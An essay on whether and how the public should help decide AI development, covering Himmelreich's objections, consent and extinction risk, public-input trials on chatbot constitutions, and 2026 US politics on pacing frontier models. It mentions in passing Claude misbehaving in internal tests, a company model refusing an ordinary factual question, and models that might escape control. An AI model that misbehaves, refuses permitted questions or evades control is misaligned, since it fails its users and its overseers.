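The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections.

Himmelreich's most basic objection is that the call for participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy. A bakery doesn't need a public vote on its recipes, and one might say the same of a software company. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) suggests a reply. Anthropic publishes a long "constitution" explaining what its model Claude should value, and the paper praises its sophistication. But no democratic body authorised those principles, and explaining them doesn't give Anthropic the authority to set them. This reply is convincing for a model that advises millions of people or might escape control, but not for an AI tool that sorts holiday photographs.

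He also considers broad participation redundant, because legislatures, courts and regulators already exist. Seger and colleagues agree that it makes sense to use existing institutions, or to model an AI agency on the US Food and Drug Administration. But they warn that such bodies can get stuck in old political fights and that their authority ends at the borders of democratic countries.

His third objection is that participation takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice. A retired engineer can attend ten evening meetings more easily than a cleaner with two jobs. Seger and colleagues concede that volunteers have only a weak claim to represent everyone else. Organisers can reduce this problem if they choose participants by lot and pay them.

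Himmelreich adds that participation is morally short-sighted and creates blind spots of its own. In reply, an essay published by Publix argues that good decisions need the values of people outside the industry, and that journalists and activists can raise neglected questions such as who owns the data. These are good reasons to listen to more people, but they don't show that those people will notice what experts miss. A local panel might worry about jobs in its own town and overlook the effects on people abroad.

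Finally, he denies that participation is the right response to the injustices that inspire calls for it. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program probably wants compensation and a law against such bias more than an invitation to a workshop. *The Right to AI* argues that citizens should be able to deliberate about the goals of AI systems and how people get redress, because otherwise an unaccountable elite will decide. A rejected applicant could want a say in those decisions as well as compensation and a law.

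In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks and object only to dismissing it too early.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, not to leave companies alone. This is compatible with what Seger and colleagues mean by democratising governance. His case against mass participation is strongest where a capable agency already exists. It is weaker for the training of frontier models, where companies still decide when to start. Making existing agencies more democratic would not change that unless they also had the power to stop a training run.

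### Must everyone agree?

A surgeon needs a patient's consent to a dangerous operation, even one that would probably help. By the same reasoning, a company whose technology may kill everyone would need everyone's consent. This is a much stronger demand than the "public buy-in" in the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, because a single refusal among eight billion people would stop the company.

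Nobody could collect that consent. Babies can't give it, and people under a dictatorship can't refuse safely. Parents and governments could answer for them, but then the decision would rest partly on authority instead of consent. Another approach is to ask what people could accept. Lagerspetz describes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that a rule is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. This can cover future people because the discussion doesn't have to take place. But someone still has to judge how it would turn out, and a developer would be tempted to imagine a favourable result. Estlund's test of what is acceptable from every reasonable point of view has the same problem.

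A strict rule of consent would also forbid too much. Every aeroplane exposes people on the ground to a tiny risk they never agreed to, and few of them think the airline has wronged them. A workable rule therefore needs a threshold of risk below which consent isn't required. Copying that threshold from ordinary safety rules would be a mistake. If a product gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 people will die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once has the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake. Seger and colleagues list acceptable risk as one of the hard questions on which cultures differ, and recommend democratic discussion to find where people agree.

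Ben Saunders's *Defining the demos* offers an alternative to widening the vote. He suggests that groups could face limits similar to those on individuals, who may run their own lives as long as they don't injure others. On this view, the company would wrong Kenyans by endangering them even if every American had voted for the training run. This is a better explanation than vote counting of why imposing the danger is wrong, but it too needs a threshold, since nearly everything a country does carries some risk for others.

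Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would let doctors prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, and a year's delay for safety work would halve the chance that the model kills everyone. If that chance is 1 percent, the delay would save 40 million expected lives, but 6 million people would die whom the model would have saved. If it is 0.1 percent, the delay would save only 4 million expected lives, fewer than the 6 million lost. The gains and losses are equal at 0.15 percent, far below the 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome that the typical researcher gave in AI Impacts' survey. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, and a smaller safety gain from the delay would weaken it.

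People who die waiting for a cure never consented to the delay. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a reason to make it easier for the people at risk to refuse than for the people who hope to benefit to insist. This supports making developers prove their case to a body that represents more than their own customers and country, though it doesn't justify giving each person a veto. The distinction between killing and failing to save also matters less when a government bans a model than when a company chooses not to build it. A government that stops others from developing a cure owes cancer patients an explanation, even though the company never owed them the cure itself.

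## What happened when the public was asked to help decide?

Since 2023, companies and nonprofits have run several trials in which ordinary people helped set rules for AI or judged whether a tool was fit to use. Participants mostly agreed with one another, and a few of their suggestions were used in products. But the organisers or their clients always made the final decisions, and no trial gave the public the power to stop a system from being built.

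### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", which in 2023 was a list of principles written by its own staff. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to write and vote on principles for another. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they used the votes to train a model.

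A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in early tests without this filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The filter also left out people who rarely think about AI but may still be affected by it.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and people could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a written principle could not satisfy, such as having the AI report crimes.

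Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers then scored each statement:

score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

Before the organisers removed invalid entries, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B agreed with a statement, overall support would be 86 percent, but the statement would score 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. A statement that 86 percent of each group supported would have the same overall support but score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get into the constitution.

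*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group. So 28 percent of group B, only about a tenth of all participants, could block a statement by withholding their agreement. A minority whose votes did not form a separate group had no such protection.

The organisers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. The cut-off excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore reflects consensus partly because it left out statements that divided people. Still, participants agreed about most things. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage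 points.

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, one AI model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the chatbot learned to give answers that the second model scored highly.

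Engineers still made decisions that shaped the result. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that early versions of the model answered "hey" by apologising for earlier responses that were "inappropriate and harmful". The company fixed this by giving less weight to harmlessness in training. Participants did not vote on that weighting, although it may affect users more than many of the written principles.

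### How the public's chatbot differed

For comparison, the team trained an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's own constitution. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasized balanced information and accessibility for disabled people more. It also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public's model | Company's model |
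|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer. The 22-point gap means raters would prefer the company's model about 53 percent of the time, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just significant.

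The public's model showed less social bias than the company's model in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the company's model refused to answer. The public's model was also more likely to decline questions about political opinions. These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution.

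In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains the reasons behind Claude's values. Anthropic sought comments on it from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and the document lists several Claude models among its authors.

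The company has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One discussion led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude then misbehaved less often in several internal tests. The participants came because of their knowledge and were not a cross-section of the public. Anthropic also plans to regularly repeat its survey of more than 50,000 Americans, which collects the public's views but does not include the public in the drafting.

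### OpenAI's grants and what followed

OpenAI instead paid other people to invent methods. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, within the limits of the law. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' projects included video discussions and ways for large groups to audit AI models. According to VentureBeat, teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next, and they struggled to reach people across digital divides and to find agreement between polarised groups.

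OpenAI then ran its own trial, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

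People agreed about 80 percent of the time with rankings made by an AI applying the Model Spec. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views, because the AI had already been trained on human preferences and might have agreed with people whatever the document contained.

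Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. Proposals to change the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. The company published its data but did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

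### Forums and citizens' panels

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most participants in each country accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have made only vague commitments to use what the public tells them.

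The Collective Intelligence Project has since run the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations that each involve about 1,000 people from dozens of countries, including people whom American surveys leave out. But the project doesn't build frontier models, so it depends on developers or governments to act on what participants say.

Citizens' assemblies take longer and examine issues in more depth. Ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened 50 people as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies such as facial recognition. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) quotes a member who was relaxed about using biometrics to withdraw money but not about the police using them to identify people in the street. The council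 could discuss whether a use was acceptable at all, which most of the company trials did not allow, but it could only make recommendations.

A smaller group, the People's Panel on AI, grew out of the complaints about Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. It was convened by Connected by Data, which helped organise the unions' letter to Rishi Sunak. According to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public*, the panel later guided a research project, Public Voices in AI, and advised on materials to help organisations involve the public. The project ended in 2025. Its researchers complain that experts in public involvement were still excluded from important processes such as the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

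### A note-taking tool for social workers

Surveys have found some demand for this kind of involvement. In a survey of 2,050 British adults for Nesta, 52 percent thought the public should be consulted before AI enters public services, and 20 percent would leave the decision to the experts. In the United States, Fathom found that 53 percent of people preferred shared decision-making about AI, while 35 percent preferred leaving it to companies.

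Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on a trial of public involvement in autumn 2025. Participants considered Magic Notes, a tool made by the British company Beam that records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to check. A recruitment agency found 101 people who broadly reflected the population and 36 who were receiving social care. They met in 18 small groups for about three and a half hours, watched videos, discussed the tool, and voted on whether social workers should use it and under what conditions.

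By the end, 83 percent of the 101 felt positive about Magic Notes and 74 percent thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Nesta's press release compares the 74 percent with the only 13 percent who were satisfied with the current social care process. These figures measure opinions of different things, so they don't show a change of opinion.

Nesta found that the share of participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46 percent before the workshops to 58 percent afterwards, a net gain of about 16 people among the 136 who answered. The workshops had no comparison group, so some participants may have become more trusting simply because they enjoyed being listened to.

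The information participants received may also have favoured the tool. It came mainly from Beam's technical tests and from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots. Beam and an independent AI expert checked the video scripts. In the discussions, participants gave a lot of weight to a finding that 93 percent of social workers valued Magic Notes.

However, almost half of the participants were concerned about inaccurate notes, and some asked whether social workers too busy to write notes would have time to check them. One participant, a manager, said their first thought was to use the time saved to give staff five extra cases. People who received care wanted to test the summaries themselves.

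Beam welcomed all the recommendations and said it was developing further training, though it had already been working on many of the ideas. More than 100 councils were piloting Magic Notes before the workshops began. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care* reports that 65,000 practitioners use the tool in more than 200 organisations, including some outside social care.

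Nesta had run a similar trial earlier in 2025 on Consult, a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations, and Nesta plans to assess more tools. In October 2025, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, commissioned a public dialogue on AI in local government. The interim results suggest that residents will help develop AI tools if the tools serve their needs and protect what they value about public services.

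### The charge of participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting people to make a decision look democratic without giving them more power over it. Arnstein made a similar complaint about American cities in 1969. Field Reid and colleagues warn that treating participation as a "tick-box exercise" can make decisions less trustworthy, legitimate and effective.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) comes close to making this charge against Anthropic, though it does not accuse the company of bad faith. Abiri argues that Anthropic's 2023 experiment proved that the public could help write a constitution and that the result would differ from the company's own. Anthropic then published its 2026 constitution without mentioning the experiment.

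The disability principle in Claude 3 shows the experiment had some effect on a product. The 50 percent overlap is also weaker evidence of a gap between Anthropic and the public than Abiri suggests, because another 1,000 Americans might have written a different list too. But his main point still holds because the company chose which of the public's ideas to keep and whether to ask again.

The organisers concede much of this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover how a company governs itself, and that it could do harm by distracting people from that question. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project calls the work "necessarily imperfect" and hopes it will lead to many more experiments. OpenAI admits that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

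OpenAI also has a reason to review the public's proposals internally. Participants saw a few answers at a time, so they could not judge whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. This justifies giving participants more evidence and time, but it doesn't explain why only OpenAI's staff should weigh the evidence.

The charge is unfair to the 2023 experiment as research, because the organisers published their data and described their questionable decisions in detail. It would be fairer against a company that cited such an experiment as proof that the public controls its models. An organiser could answer the charge by promising in advance to adopt every proposal that passes an agreed threshold, or to publicly explain each refusal.

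### Could anyone say no?

None of these trials let the public decide whether a system should be built. In Anthropic's experiment, every principle had to begin "Choose the response that", which left no way to write a principle against building the chatbot. OpenAI's participants compared answers that AI models had already written.

Nesta's groups came closest to helping decide, since they voted on whether social workers should use Magic Notes. But their vote was not binding, and it came after the pilots. Several groups said the discussion should have happened earlier, and one participant complained that technology developers tend to ask "can we?" rather than "should we?". Nesta now advises councils to consult people before deciding whether to adopt a tool.

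Most of the AI researchers University College London surveyed would also rather involve the public after a system exists. One practical argument is that people can judge a tool they have seen more easily than a model nobody has trained. But the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied a proposed laboratory in 1976 while the research was on hold, and it advised a council that could have banned the work. A panel on a frontier training run would need a developer willing to wait for its answer, or a government able to make the developer wait.

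## Who decides in practice, and does public opinion matter?

At the end of 2026, AI companies decide which models to train and release, subject to any limits governments set. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the federal government has set very few. American voters have had a clear effect on where companies can build data centres, but much less effect on which models they train.

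### What the companies proposed in November

Anthropic chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks. No outside body ordered the delay or had the power to overrule it. Lotz reports that the company would wait longer if it needed to. She notes that Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so the next delay may also have to satisfy public shareholders.

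Dario Amodei no longer wants such choices to be voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

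*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training runs or releases. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave it 30 days to use each model to develop the next. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would leave 106 days.

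On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed different limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

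perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a threshold that moves whenever safeguards improve sets no upper limit, but it could still stop a company with inadequate safeguards if someone other than the company judged them.

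Amodei's proposal would give American voters an indirect say in the decision, through officials who answer to them. An agreement among companies would give voters no say unless a government joined it. Unlike the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, neither proposal makes public consent a condition.

### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him saying that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. Businesses that adapt many small models for their own use would have to pay for them repeatedly.

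The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei writes about frontier legislation, and a law limited to the few most powerful models would not apply to a hospital's scheduling assistant. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection would be stronger against a law that covered more of these.

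Two of Amodei's positions weigh against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the rules from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei says federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. The wording of an actual bill would be better evidence than an essay, since one clause on state law could reverse much of what he proposes.

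Sacks has also suggested a different selfish motive. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that when he dared the companies in September to slow down by themselves, he added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, the courts already influence the pace of AI development.

Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, has the opposite politics to Sacks but also distrusts Amodei's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, whereas Sacks would leave the companies to slow themselves down.

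### Trump and Congress

Trump has rejected a slowdown since Amodei first called for one. In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the warnings were exaggerated, according to MPR News. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. He wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety instead.

The administration did negotiate a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. They also report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want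 to stop training new ones. Those employees can warn or resign, but their employers still decide whether to release the models and train new ones.

### Forty defeats for data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

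More than half of the data centre measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them altogether. Illinois had seven measures, some of them advisory and therefore non-binding.

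These votes took place where data centres were already controversial, so 40 out of 41 is not an estimate of national opinion. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists local control as a concern. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years.

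These voters succeeded partly because American towns already control how companies use land. A binding local measure needs a majority in a single election. A federal law usually needs a majority in the House, the votes of 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature, so a minority can block it at several points.

The question on the ballot also mattered. A voter who cares most about food prices can vote against a data centre without giving anything up, but in a Senate race she has to choose between candidates with positions on dozens of issues. And nobody can plausibly argue to the residents of Piqua that putting the next building in another county would make the United States lose to China.

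For the same reason, a local ban does little to slow AI development unless refusals become so common that computing power runs short.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on the same day. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres and promises to regulate AI were among the "cornerstones" of winning Democratic campaigns in Nevada, Texas and Ohio. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Republican Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

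Candidates who campaign on AI may win for other reasons. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. That fits polls in which few voters named AI among their top issues. Democrats won by wide margins nationally, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. A fair test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI gained more votes than Democrats in similar seats who did not.

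The election may change policy anyway, because politicians act on what they think voters punished. Porter quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicting "a tsunami of new rules and oversight", and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas for technology executives. Global share prices fell to 18-month lows that week amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI, though other factors may have contributed.

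Trump drew the opposite lesson from the vote. Two days later he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings. He seems to have meant data centres, since he was addressing states that might want "to become RICH by having them".

### The campaign groups

Frontier AI developers or their leaders funded groups on both sides of the election spending on AI, so the split was not simply between industry and its critics. Leading the Future, which prefers one national set of AI rules to differing state laws, launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, received $20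 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

Those sums cover only early fundraising and a single donation, but they suggest that the industry's side started with much more money. Transformer concluded that the industry's groups still did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

The results show that a large fund could not guarantee victory, but they don't establish that voters rewarded safety. Campaign groups choose their races, and one that backs candidates who are already ahead will have a good record whatever it spends. In a Democratic landslide, a group that backed many Republicans would also have lost often, even if nobody noticed its advertisements.

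### Outside views in Brussels, Beijing and the United Nations

The European Union has done the most to incorporate outside advice into its rules. Its AI Act came into force in 2024, and 13 independent experts then drafted a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others contributed. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which critics of corporate lobbying saw as privileged access. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models.

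This process consults organised groups more than the public. A Portuguese nurse's view, for example, could be represented only if an organisation shared it and had staff to read the drafts. She has a stronger claim to a say through the elected European Parliament, which had to approve the Act.

China's government asks for public comment on draft rules, but citizens can't vote out the officials who write them. In April 2023 it published draft rules that would have required chatbot output to be true and accurate. Companies and legal scholars called that standard unworkable, and after a month of public comments, the final version instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Outside views can therefore change Chinese rules on technical points, but they are much less likely to change the government's decision to promote AI. In 2026 the United States and China agreed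 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would give a foreign government a narrow channel as well. Amodei applauds this step.

The United Nations includes countries that build no frontier models in discussions of AI governance. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, although the United States voted against it. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and no developer has to obey the Dialogue. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Trump told the General Assembly he would encourage AI rather than rein it in.

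Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has since called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis endorsed it on the same day the other companies made their proposals. A treaty could give citizens of countries such as Kenya or Vietnam an indirect say in decisions about frontier models. Nothing at the United Nations gives them that yet.

### Why hasn't opinion become policy?

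The simplest explanation is that AI has low salience for voters. If they want caution but choose their representatives for other reasons, politicians can ignore that preference without losing many votes. The data-centre votes support this explanation, because voters restricted part of the industry once they could vote on that question by itself. But the evidence is imperfect, since people were voting on their electricity bills and water as much as on AI. Low salience also doesn't explain why politicians would want to ignore the public.

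Organised money could be the reason. Companies and investors care about AI rules constantly, while most voters rarely think about them, and lobbyists can work on details that never reach the news. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing rules on high-risk uses of AI after companies and some governments complained about the burden.

But American evidence for the money explanation is mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. The industry's campaign groups did poorly in 2026. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers regarded AI's leaders as a political liability.

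Several leaders of frontier developers were publicly asking for laws, which also makes it hard to argue that their companies used money to keep lawmakers from acting. Other investors and companies still oppose those laws, and stopping a bill is easier than passing one, so money may matter more for blocking rules than for passing them.

Trump and Johnson themselves gave rivalry between countries as their reason in September. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also attributes Trump's refusal to competition with China, and considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. This explanation fits the contrast between local and national politics, since a town can refuse a data centre without giving China any noticeable advantage. It describes leaders better than voters, most of whom preferred careful development to racing China in the 2025 Fox News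 poll.

Politicians may also cite China because it sounds better than their other reasons. Trump's message after the election was about riches and did not mention China. The AI boom has supported American share prices and construction, which would give any president a motive to protect it even if China had no AI industry. The hotline also shows that rivalry doesn't rule out all cooperation.

AI's low salience among voters and the president's own priorities together explain most of what happened in Washington in 2026. The evidence on money is too thin to say how much it added. The new Congress will provide a better test. If Congress passes a popular bill on frontier AI and Trump vetoes it, his priorities will have been the main obstacle. If such a bill never reaches a vote even though Democrats control both houses, lobbying and indifference will be more plausible explanations.
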